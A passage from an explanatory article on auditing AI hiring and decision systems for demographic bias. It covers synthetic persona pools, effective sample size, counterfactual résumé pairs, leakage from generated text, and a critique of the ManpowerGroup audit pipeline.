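- a profile with further entries in the model's own words, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences;
- a free description that a model wrote from the bare profile.

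A language model then voted as each person in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, both wrote the profiles and cast the votes, the bare profiles came closest to the real 2024 result. The more detail the model had added to the profiles, the further left the vote moved. With free descriptions, the Democrats won every state, whereas the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, actually won 31 of the 50. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted left, even though the model had presumably seen those results in its training data.

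Much of the drift must come from the material that the generator added. All four versions started from the same census traits, so wrong shares of age, sex or race cannot explain it. The voting model's own politics cannot fully explain it either, because in tests across six open models, the bias remained when models voted on profiles written by other models. In one version the mechanism may be very simple, since entering "Democrat" under political affiliation largely determines the vote.

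Li and colleagues suggest that the tone of the free descriptions plays a part. The more a model wrote, the more positive and subjective the text became. Descriptions of people in Florida were full of words like "proud", "family" and "community" and lacked terms for hardship or bad experiences. A model might well give progressive answers when it plays people whom a model has described as warm and contented, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

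The drift also appeared outside elections. As models generated more detail about them, the simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, a humanities degree to one in science or engineering, and the musical *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the answers changed but not whether they became less accurate. The direction also depends on the model. Yi-34B, which the researchers examined separately, leaned strongly to the right. Prompts that urged neutrality made no substantial difference.

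In a fairness audit, matching the real population's proportions on a few traits is weak evidence that a simulated pool is representative. The system being tested may also respond to income, opinions or tone of writing, all of which the language model generated.

### Too little variety within a group

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, measured how much the people in a group resemble one another. They had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about men and women from four American ethnic groups, in 13 formats such as biographies and funny stories. With 500 texts per prompt, this came to 52,000 texts. They turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and compared every pair of texts from the same prompt by cosine similarity:

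cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about white Americans were. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice, he", and the hero then "shattered" stereotypes in one story and "defied" them in the other.

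Shared subject matter explains part of this, since GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often for the minority groups. But the difference persisted both among texts about hardship and among the rest. The researchers' margins of error are too narrow, because they treated nearly 13 million pairs as independent although each text appears in 499 of them. The ethnic differences are still credible, since they reappeared with six other ways of computing the embeddings. The gender difference is small enough to ignore.

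Newer models show the same pattern. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, collected short stories about Black and white men and women from six models. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about white people in five of the models, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five. In all three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 from 2025, stories about white men varied most and stories about Black women varied least.

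People often suggest raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word, but an experiment found that changing it did not remove the bias. More randomness may vary a story's wording without changing its plot. A higher temperature would help if the model were more certain of its next word when writing about some groups than about others. Lee and Jeon later tested for this by computing the entropy of the next-word probabilities. They found no difference between women and men in any model, and no consistent difference between Black and white people.

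*When AI Writes Personas* (Sethi, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) applied eleven measures of lexical diversity to 600 descriptions from five models. The simplest measure divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. GPT-4o averaged 0.72, which counts as high, and none of the measures depended meaningfully on the persona's age, gender or country. These results don't necessarily conflict with the findings above, because the measures describe only the vocabulary within each text, and a thousand copies of one richly worded biography would all score well. The study is some evidence that models don't write in poorer language about some groups, but it doesn't show whether the personas resemble one another.

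### How many people are really in the pool

Near-copies make an audit look more precise than it is. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent people who would give an equally precise average. If *n* profiles fall into clusters of *m* similar ones, then

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two profiles from the same cluster. When ρ is 0, the clusters don't matter. When it is 1, each cluster counts as one person.

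A hypothetical pool of 1,000 profiles in 50 clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.8 within clusters, has an effective size of 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 62. If half the profiles pass a screening program, the usual formula for 1,000 independent people gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 12. An apparent gap of 5 points between this pool and another could easily be noise.

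Generating more profiles hardly helps if they fall into the same clusters. With 10,000 profiles in those 50 clusters, the effective size would still be about 62. To raise it, the auditor needs profiles of more kinds of people, which would add clusters.

The correlation in the formula is between the profiles' audit outcomes, such as scores, but similar wording may not predict similar scores. A reasonable check is to cluster the profiles by embedding similarity and estimate the margin of error by resampling whole clusters instead of single profiles. The auditor should do this separately for each demographic group. If the generator writes more uniform profiles of Black women than of white men, the same number of profiles may give a less precise result for Black women.

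### Building a better pool

The most thorough remedy for wrong shares and combinations of traits is to draw each person's traits together from census microdata, which are anonymized records of individual people. Each combination then comes from a real person. An auditor who instead draws income from one table of totals and health insurance from another can get, in an example from Li and colleagues, someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford insurance. Argyle and colleagues similarly took their backstories from participants in an election survey.

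The method covers only what the census records. The generator still supplies opinions, hobbies, temperament and the style of a cover letter, and the election experiment shows how much harm these additions can do. The census also describes residents, who may differ from the people who apply for a given job or loan. An employer's or lender's own records are a better source on applicants, if the auditor can get them.

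Where no suitable records exist, the auditor can choose the proportions directly. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a tool in which the user lists the possible values of each trait and their probabilities. The program draws a set of tags for each person, such as "age: 22" and "job_title: research assistant", and a language model then turns the tags into a description. The tags remain on file, so the auditor knows which traits each person was supposed to have.

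This means the generator no longer sets the shares, but a language model still has some influence on them. Drawing each trait from its own list can produce impossible people, so the tool asks a language model to discard contradictory or "highly improbable" combinations. The model may also discard unusual but real people, and the final pool may not match the probabilities that the user set. A fixed list of impossible combinations, written by the auditor, would be safer.

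The generator's wording also still differed by gender. In a trial with 1,000 personas, "resilient" appeared 110 times in descriptions of women and 45 times in descriptions of men. A ratio of more than two to one is hard to dismiss in an audit, although Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues call such differences marginal, and they are marginal as a share of all adjectives.

Their tags record what each trait is, but it would also help to record whether it came from the census, the auditor or the generator. These labels would let an auditor rerun the test without the generator's additions, much as Li and colleagues compared bare profiles with embellished ones, though the labels correct nothing by themselves. If a gap between groups disappears in the rerun, the additions were probably involved, although the system may also have needed that information to show its real behavior.

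Microdata and tags can both leave too few members of a small subgroup. If a combination occurs in 1 person in 500, a faithful sample of 1,000 will contain about two. A quota solves this by setting a minimum number for each combination that matters, and the auditor then weights the results back to the real shares. In the résumé example, a quota for Black applicants without a degree would have exposed the penalty. But someone has to think of each combination beforehand, and the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four levels of education, five age bands and disability status make 400 cells, so even 30 people in each would require 12,000 profiles.

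A generator can also meet a quota of 50 people with 50 near-copies of one biography, and this is most likely for groups about which it has the least information. Setting the quota as a number of distinct clusters would prevent this. If the generator cannot produce enough clusters no matter how the auditor varies the facts in the prompt, the remaining people will have to come from real records or interviews.

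## Making pairs that differ only in the protected attribute

An auditor who uses counterfactual pairs gives a system two versions of an application that differ in a protected attribute, then subtracts one score from the other. The result is the direct effect of the attribute only if the versions match in every other way. If other details differ too, the measured gap also includes the system's reaction to them.

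### What leakage does to a result

Suppose a screening program scores applicants on their sex and on other features, such as years of experience. The average score of the women's versions minus that of the men's versions is then

measured gap = D + Σ βₖ · Δₖ, summed over all other features *k*

D is the direct effect, βₖ is the number of points the program gives for one unit of feature *k*, and Δₖ is how much more of that feature the generator gave the women than the men. The measured gap is the direct effect plus the inherited bias, which is the effect of the other content times the difference in that content.

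Take an invented program that adds 1.5 points for a woman's name and 2 points for each year of experience. An auditor has a generator write separate résumés for women and men, and it gives the women 0.92 fewer years, the gap that Guilbeault and colleagues measured in GPT-4o mini's résumés. The measured gap is

1.5 + 2 × (−0.92) = −0.34 points.

The auditor reports a slight bias against women, although the program favors them. If the auditor had written one résumé and changed only the name, both versions would have had the same experience and the gap would have been +1.5. With other direct effects, the same leakage does other kinds of damage:

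| Direct effect of a woman's name | Effect of 0.92 fewer years | Measured gap | Result of the leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.84 | −1.84 | Invents a bias against women |
| +1.84 | −1.84 | 0 | Hides a bias in favor of women |
| +1.5 | −1.84 | −0.34 | Reverses a bias in favor of women |
| −1 | −1.84 | −2.84 | Exaggerates a bias against women |

Generating more résumés doesn't help. It reduces the random error, so the auditor only becomes more confident in the wrong number.

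It is usually easier to make the other differences zero from the start, or at least zero on average, than to measure each one and subtract its effect. Differences in tone or emphasis are hard to measure, and the auditor rarely knows how the program weighs them. The formula also holds only if the program gives a year of experience the same weight for women and men, which may not be true.

### A new résumé for every name

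The simplest way to make synthetic applicants is also the most open to leakage. Koh, Plata and Chai (2023), in *BAD*, gave the free version of ChatGPT a full name and asked for a sample résumé, starting a new chat each time. They collected 240 résumés, 30 for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. The prompt didn't mention an occupation, so ChatGPT supplied one, and which one it supplied depended on the name. It made 54% of the men software engineers, but only 20% of the women and none of the 30 white women. It gave marketing jobs to 34% of the men and 63% of the women.

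Koh and colleagues wanted to measure ChatGPT's own bias, so these differences were their result. The same résumés would be useless for auditing another system, because a program that ignored names but gave software engineers 10 points more than everyone else would score the men 3.4 points higher on average (10 × (0.54 − 0.20) = 3.4). Specifying the occupation in the prompt would remove that difference, but Guilbeault and colleagues found gaps in age and experience even within occupations.

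### Scenarios written by a model

Leakage can be much harder to spot than this. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on many kinds of decisions, using cases written by a language model. The language model generated 96 topics, from loans to organ transplants. For each one it wrote a paragraph about a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, and a yes-or-no question. The researchers kept 70 of these scenarios. A model then filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, producing 9,450 prompts.

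Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes, which was meant to be the good outcome, for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to for people over 60. The prompts seemed fine, as human raters gave a sample of them an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the prompts with one another instead. They sorted them into 1,890 groups that should have differed only in race, but in 91% of the groups something else differed too. In one scenario, about a 60-year-old who wants to join the military, the model described the white woman as "elderly", the Hispanic woman as "young" and the Asian man as "not traditionally young". Typing errors also differed between versions of the prompt. Raters who judge one prompt at a time cannot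 notice these differences.

The scenarios had other faults. In two of them, including one about suspending a customer's account, a "yes" was bad for the person. In another, the gender described a therapist and the race described the patient.

Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of the scenarios as fixed templates, in which a program changes only the words for race and gender and the grammar that depends on them. On these templates, GPT-4.1 and a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, still favored Black people, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the leakage. Christian and Mazor didn't retest Claude 2.0, so it's unknown how much the leakage distorted its scores.

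Templates are also far easier to check than finished prompts. Christian and Mazor estimate that one person can read all 70 templates in under two hours, while few research teams could read all 9,450 prompts.

Researchers still use scenarios of this kind, sometimes in a form that prevents leakage altogether. In an example from *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), a single paragraph describes a photographer's work, and the model has to choose whether an editor should publish the man's picture or the woman's. The description can't differ between the candidates because they share it. But the question makes gender conspicuous, and a model may behave differently when the purpose of the test is obvious.

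### Changing only the name

Swapping the name on a fixed text, as Gao and colleagues did in their audit of 14 models, produces pairs that differ only in the name. Most such pairs add nothing to the measured gap, because both applicants get the same decision. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the decisions differed in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the white applicant got the interview in 953 of these, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, which is the racial gap Gao and colleagues reported.

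To test whether chance could explain the imbalance, they used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here *b* and *c* are the two counts of pairs with different decisions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Any result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 95% level. The model favored men over women by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

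Gao and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier audit by Veldanda and colleagues, which found no bias by race or gender. That audit used résumés collected from the web, so the candidates also differed in education, experience and skills. These differences can hide a real effect, as in the second row of the table above.

The fixed text still has to be chosen carefully. If it describes an applicant so strong or so weak that the decision is never in doubt, changing the name will have no visible effect, even if the system is biased.

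An average gap of zero doesn't prove that names have no influence either. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of fixed résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three sentences of facts and one on how well the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative sentence varied more with the name, mostly in rare, extreme cases. When a model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, the name could change the outcome in either direction, without consistently helping or hurting any group. Reporting the share of pairs that received different decisions, along with the average gap, would show this effect. That share was 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

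### When any change of wording changes the answer

Some of those differing decisions may have nothing to do with race or sex, because trivial changes to a prompt often change a language model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording one sentence without altering its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not significant.

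They therefore recommend also comparing each original text with a paraphrase that changes about as many words as the swap does. In one case, swapping the patient's gender changed a single word, so the paraphrase also changed only one, from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". If the swap changes the answers no more than the paraphrase does, there is little reason to attribute the change to gender.

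When Yang and colleagues applied this method to Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios with two Llama 3.1 models, none of the 14 differences by age, race or gender could be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. Yet on the larger model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

This is weaker evidence against bias than it sounds, because the tests compared how much the answers changed and ignored the direction. Harmless rewording should move answers up about as often as down, while discrimination moves them mostly one way. General sensitivity to wording could account for many of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 differing decisions, but it probably doesn't explain why they split 953 to 443. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias when they tested for direction on a set of professional biographies. The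 paraphrase comparison is most useful when an audit reports only how often answers changed.

### Randomizing the rest of the résumé

Applicants don't have to be identical if the differences between them are unrelated to the protected attribute. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and gave each a random name. They made about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. Any two résumés differ in many ways, but the differences average out between the groups.

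Chance differences between the groups average out only in large samples. Suppose experience has a standard deviation of three years. With 100 résumés per group, the average experience of two groups will typically differ by about 0.4 years by chance, nearly half the gap in the worked example. With 90,000 per group, roughly what An and colleagues had for each combination of race and gender, the typical difference falls to about 0.01 years. The auditor needs more résumés but sees how the system treats many kinds of applicants. The method works only if the content is drawn without regard to the name. If a language model turned the drawn facts into prose after seeing the name, leakage could return.

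GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men on average. It scored Black applicants only 0.07 points lower than white ones, which was not significant at the usual level. But that average hid a difference between Black women, who scored 0.38 points higher than white men, and Black men, who scored 0.30 points lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely than white men to be hired, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely. An auditor who compares only one attribute at a time can therefore get a misleading result, even with perfectly matched applicants.

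In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the team later described the same pattern in several leading models. Gao and colleagues found no penalty for Black names in any model after GPT-3.5-turbo, but their racial gaps combine men and women, so they could have missed a penalty that affected only Black men.

The two teams' results conflict more directly on women. GPT-3.5 favored women in An and colleagues' scores but disadvantaged them in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions. Both designs prevent leakage, so the disagreement probably comes from the type of decision, the wording of the prompt or the version of the model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two other résumé-screening audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found none. Even results from well-made pairs may not carry over to another system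 or task.

### Variations written by a model and checked by another

Swapping a name takes a line of code, but showing that an applicant is religious or speaks fluent Spanish requires new text. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model looked at 30 applications and suggested features that might influence a decision. For each feature, a model rewrote applications in two versions, one emphasizing the feature and one removing it. Another model discarded features whose versions also differed in other ways.

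The quality check removed 42% of the suggested features, which suggests that models often change more than they were told to. The researchers tested the rest on seven models, which made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. All the gender effects they reported favored women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favored minorities, by up to six percentage points. The method also found effects nobody had thought to look for. For example, QwQ-32B, another Chinese model, was four points more likely to interview applicants who spoke Spanish, for a job whose description didn't mention languages. The reported effects deliberately leave out any influence that the tested model acknowledged in its written reasoning.

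Automated checking reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. The judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time, counting ratings one point apart as agreement. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that remaining differences could affect even the apparent direction of a bias. The risk is smaller for gender and race, since those edits in the hiring test mostly changed only names and pronouns. Effects of religion or writing style are more suspect because they rest on longer rewrites.

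The result depends less on the judge if the model that writes the résumés is never given the applicant's group. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model reword a copy of a résumé and added names or awards only afterwards. They also read 80 pairs themselves, including some with deliberate differences in skill, and removed four that contained small errors.

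### What a name signals

Swapping names keeps the surrounding text the same but doesn't control for the class or generation that each name suggests. If the Black names in an audit sound more working-class than the white ones, the measured gap is the effect of race plus the product of the effect of class and the difference in class. This is the same formula as before, but here the auditor, rather than the generator, introduced the difference through the choice of names, so a fixed template can't remove it. Tamkin and colleagues list the choice of names among the limits of their own audit.

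Matching the names on class, as Armstrong and colleagues did, reduces the problem, and using many names per group keeps one odd name from deciding the result. An auditor can also check whether models infer the intended group from each name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, took names from North Carolina's voter records and kept the 20 that most strongly indicated each combination of race and gender. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones. This shows that the models recognized the groups, but not that they inferred nothing else from the names. The most distinctive names for a race may also signal class.

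The size of the effect also depends on how the prompt signals race. Claude 2.0 favored minority applicants much less when Tamkin and colleagues gave them names typical of their race instead of stating it, and for Black names the effect was no longer significant. Nghiem and colleagues treat their racial categories as labels for what names signal, not as people's true race. An auditor should likewise report the effect of particular names or labels, not "the effect of race".

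A more serious objection to name swaps is that real applicants from different groups differ in much more than their names, and a system can react to any of those differences. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* points to evidence that employers can infer an applicant's gender from the wording of a résumé. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compares 350 texts in seven dialects with the same texts in standard German and reports bias that changing names would not reveal.

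Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from real job applications, but a simple statistical model still predicted both quite accurately. A hiring system that deleted names before scoring would therefore pass every name-swap test but could still penalize people for characteristics correlated with their race or gender.

Auditors can make their pairs more detailed without using a generator to pick the details. Castleman and colleagues divide an applicant's features into those that matter for the job and those that don't, and treat two applicants as equal if they match on everything that matters. The two versions may therefore also differ in clubs, hobbies or writing style, as long as the auditor decides how. Tan and colleagues did something similar with their ethnic markers in Singapore.

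It isn't always clear which features matter, though. Speaking Spanish, for example, is useful in some jobs but irrelevant to others. Castleman and colleagues signaled group membership with awards from professional associations for that group. But an award is also an achievement, and an award from an association of white professionals would suggest something quite different about a person than one from an association of Black professionals.

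### The direct effect or the total difference

How much of this an audit should include depends on what the auditor wants to know. The direct effect shows whether a system treats similar people differently because of a protected attribute or a signal of it. It is the right measure for a developer who suspects that a model reacts to names. The total difference is the gap in outcomes between the women and men who actually apply, whatever its cause. New York City's rules on automated hiring require a measure of this kind, which compares the rate at which a tool selects each group with the highest rate for any group.

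A direct effect of the protected attribute and a total difference between groups can each exist without the other. A program that rewards unbroken employment may reject more women than men even if it ignores sex. A total difference can also arise because one group's applicants are better qualified, so it doesn't prove discrimination.

Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district without changing them. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get the top score of 5, but white applicants were more likely to get at least a 4. From these scores, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was biased or the applicants differed.

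*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) used eight versions of every application, one for each combination of race and gender, made by changing the name, pronouns, title and college. The eight models tested generally rated the female and minority versions moderately higher. The paper suggests that developers' efforts to correct bias may be the cause.

Separately generated résumés are an unreliable substitute for real applicants. The women and men in them differ in many ways, as real people do, but the generator has invented those differences. Suppose that, in the worked example, the women who really apply have half a year more experience than the men. The real total difference is then 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = +2.5 points, while the generated résumés give −0.34. That figure is wrong for both the total and the direct effect, which is +1.5. The generated résumés would give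 the right total only if the generator's differences had the same overall effect on the score as the real ones. To check this, the auditor would need data on real applicants, and could then run the real applications through the system instead.

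## Checking the pairs and cancelling unintended changes

When a language model writes both versions of a résumé, the auditor has to find out whether it changed anything besides the protected attribute. The auditor can look for unwanted changes and discard the faulty pairs, or arrange the comparison so that the changes cancel out. The ManpowerGroup pipeline of Yashwant and colleagues relies on instructions to the generator and a check for faulty pairs, and their paper describes it in enough detail to show where such an audit can go wrong.

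### The ManpowerGroup pipeline

The pipeline starts from a job description and a list of demographic changes to test, which either the auditor or a language model can supply. It then works as follows:

1. The generator writes neutral résumés with no name, age, photo, nationality, religion or disability. Some fit the job and others deliberately don't.
2. The generator receives each neutral résumé in full and writes several demographic versions of it. Its instructions are to keep the skills, experience and relevance to the job, and to add only the listed signals, such as a name, an age, a long commute, a language or a disability.
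3. Another model translates every résumé, and an optional further one notes which protected attributes a reader could infer from it.
4. A language model condenses each résumé into a short English text with fields for role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains.
5. The candidate's score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of this text and of the job description.

The audit includes unsuitable candidates because a ranker can discriminate by promoting unqualified members of a favored group. An audit with only qualified candidates would miss this.

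As an example, Yashwant and colleagues ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate appeared in ten versions, one neutral and nine demographic. The researchers calculated nine metrics for every version and graded each of the 90 results as pass, investigate or fail. Eighty-six passed, four needed investigation and none failed, which counts as "low risk" under the pipeline's scoring formula.

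| Metric | Range over the nine demographic versions | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | At most 0.02 either way |
| Average change in rank, divided by 10 | 0.43 to 0.53 | At most 0.50 |
| Candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% | At most 5% |
| Share of the neutral top 10 that stays | 0.84 to 0.92 | At least 0.80 |
| The same share relative to the neutral version's | 0.84 to 0.92 | At least 0.80 |
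| Share of qualified candidates in the top 15 | 0.82 to 0.88 | At least 0.80 |
| How near the top the qualified candidates stand | 0.78 to 0.84 | At least 0.80 |
| Gap from neutral in the share of qualified candidates in the top 15 | 0 to 0.04 | At most 0.10 |
| Larger of that gap and the one for unqualified candidates | 0 to 0.04 | At most 0.10 |

One of the four results to investigate was the average change in rank for a version that describes an older French woman with a disability. The other three measured how high the qualified candidates ranked. One of those was for the neutral version, so it reflects the quality of the ranker, not bias.

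### How much the 86 passes show

The count of passes overstates the evidence because the 90 results include comparisons of the neutral version with itself, for which seven of the nine metrics are perfect by definition.

Several metrics also agree mostly because of how they are calculated. The shortlist always has ten places, so each candidate who leaves is replaced by another. A version that keeps 84% of the neutral top ten loses 1.6 candidates on average and gains 1.6, so 3.2% of the 100 candidates move on or off the shortlist. The fifth row of the table divides the share that stays by the neutral version's own share, which is always 1, so the result is 0.84 again. Three other metrics are calculated from the number of qualified candidates in the top 15.

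More seriously, the pipeline ranks each version of a candidate only against the same version of the other candidates. Suppose the ranker takes 0.015 off the score of everyone with a disability. In a list of only people with disabilities, everyone loses the same amount and the order stays the same. Eight of the nine metrics depend only on the order, so they would be the same as for the neutral version. Only the average change in score would reveal the penalty, but 0.015 is within the tolerance of 0.02.

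Real applicants with and without disabilities compete in the same list. If neighboring scores in that list are 0.002 apart, a penalty of 0.015 moves a person down seven places. The paper doesn't report how far apart the scores were, so it's hard to judge whether a tolerance of 0.02 is strict or loose. An auditor can avoid the problem by placing one candidate's demographic version among the other 99 neutral résumés, noting how far it moves, and repeating this for every candidate. This only requires more sorting of the existing scores.

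The rank metrics do detect uneven changes, in which a version raises some candidates' scores more than others'. In all nine versions, candidates moved by four to five places on average. But having a model rewrite a résumé might cause some of that movement even without a demographic change, and the study had no control for this.

Each of the nine versions also changes two to four of the pipeline's five categories, although the paper's introduction describes adding one kind of demographic signal at a time. The version with the largest changes in both score and rank made the candidate female, older and disabled, so its result can't show which of these attributes mattered.

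Combined effects can even cancel each other out. Another version adds both English and a disability. If the ranker added 0.01 for English and subtracted 0.01 for the disability, the average change would be zero. English can also be a genuine qualification.

Only two of the nine versions differ in just one category. Both describe a young French man with a disability who speaks English, but one lives far from the job and the other nearby. Their average score changes were 0.0025 and 0.0013, so the distance made almost no difference. A regression across all ten versions could estimate the other effects separately, but only by assuming that the effects add up. An and colleagues' results for Black men and Black women show that they may not. Testing each attribute alone, and then the combinations that matter, would be simpler and more convincing.

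Even the neutral résumés may not be neutral. According to the paper's description of the first step, they have no name or age, but one of its tables classifies them as belonging to young French men who live nearby and have no disability. If they contain no personal details, every comparison also includes the effect of adding such details, whatever they are.

### A check that uses the ranker's own score

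Yashwant and colleagues recognized that the generator might alter a candidate's qualifications while adding the demographic signals. To detect this, they propose calculating a "qualification drift" for a sample of pairs:

drift = | s(demographic version, job) − s(neutral version, job) |

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between a résumé and the job description. They would take a large drift as a sign that the generator had changed the qualifications.

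But *s* is also the score whose fairness the audit is testing, so the drift is the size of the change that the audit would report as possible bias. A drop of 0.03 in *s* could mean either that the generator left out a skill or that the ranker penalizes people with disabilities. A drift of zero is no more informative, because an added skill could hide a penalty. The check works only if the ranker responds to qualifications and ignores demographic signals, which is what the audit is meant to find out.

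Two details suggest that rewriting caused at least part of the score changes. The ranker works from the condensed text, which has fields for skills and education but none for a name, an age or a disability. The average score also rose in all nine versions. The simpler explanation for this is that the generator's second pass brought every résumé slightly closer to the wording of the job description, rather than that the ranker favors older women, men with North African names and people with disabilities alike.

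Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's limits. They present it as a worked example, not a verdict on any deployed system. All the numbers come from one run with one random seed, and the researchers consider repeated trials necessary before anyone relies on such results externally, including for legal purposes. A fixed rule, not a recruiter, determined which candidates counted as qualified. The researchers also warn that the generator could add stereotypes and suggest that people review a sample of its versions.

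Some of their safeguards are worth copying. They require auditors to set the thresholds before calculating results and to keep a single locked configuration, so that nobody can adjust a threshold until the results look good. They also correct for the large number of statistical tests and use models from different families at different stages. However, the company has not published the code, prompts or résumés, so outsiders have to request access to check the pairs.

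### Independent checks of the qualifications

A useful check has to measure qualifications without the system under test. The most direct way is to ask people who don't know which version is which. For example, a recruiter can compare the two versions, with names and other demographic signals blanked out, and decide whether one candidate is better qualified. The recruiter has to see both versions at once, unlike the raters of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios.

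Faults can remain after an automatic check. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, a reviewer read 100 rewritten texts that a language model had already accepted. The rewriting had removed the intended feature in 98 of them, and the correct classification had stayed the same, as it should have, in 94. The texts were online comments and short reasoning exercises, so the rates for résumés could be quite different.

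The effect of six faults in 100 pairs on the average gap depends on which versions they affect. If each fault removes a qualification worth 10 points, three in women's versions and three in men's would cancel out. Six in women's versions would shift the gap by 0.6 points, more than the 0.45 points by which GPT-3.5 favored women in An and colleagues' audit. An auditor should therefore record which version each fault favors. The number of pairs read limits what a check can establish. A reader who finds no faults in 100 pairs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true fault rate is below about 3%.

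Comparing facts by program is cheaper and can cover every pair. The program extracts employers, dates, degrees and skills from both versions and lists the differences. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, used simpler checks of this kind on rewritten reviews, articles and chatbot answers. They rejected a rewrite if it changed a number, altered the count of negations or added a web address. They also set limits on its length and on its overlap with the original, measured as

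overlap = words in both versions / words in either version

When the rewriter shortened a text, for example, the overlap in content words had to be at least 0.55. For a collection of research papers, the language model's rewrites failed the number check, so Shin and Sala could use only formatting changes made by a program.

They acknowledge that a text can pass these checks even if its meaning has changed. On a résumé, the checks would catch a change from seven years to six, but they could easily miss one from "led a team" to "supported a team".

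An auditor can also use a separate scorer that never sees the protected attribute. For a woman with a disability, this means deleting names, pronouns and any mention of disability from both her résumé and the comparison résumé. If the scores still differ on average, the generator must have changed something else, which the qualification drift should have measured.

The deletion has to be thorough, because Cheng and colleagues' classifier could still recognize groups even after the researchers removed every explicit reference to them. Scoring with a fixed points scheme for years of experience, degrees and required skills is safer than using another language model, which might respond to any remaining traces.

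*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), an audit of software that grades call-center workers, uses a language model to check that altered transcripts keep their meaning. This is a reasonable first filter, but the checking model may overlook unintended changes that reflect associations it shares with the model that made them.

Two versions can also have the same qualifications while one describes an unlikely person. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated pipeline produced a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Such people exist, but the system under test may be reacting to the unusual combination rather than the religion.

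Restricting the edits prevents most of these problems. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), the model may only insert a fixed phrase about a person, by replacing short strings that each occur exactly once. A second prompt then screens out impossible results, such as a person too young for the stated role. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies bias in language models that grade text, tests seven kinds of change. Four add a short line before or after an answer and leave the answer itself unchanged. Two others reword the prose, and the researchers needed a human evaluation to confirm that these had not lowered its quality.

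An auditor can indicate a name or a disability on a résumé with a fixed phrase. But growing up in another country or spending years caring for a relative might affect many parts of a résumé, so an auditor who wants to test for such differences may have to let a model rewrite the text.

### Rewriting twice

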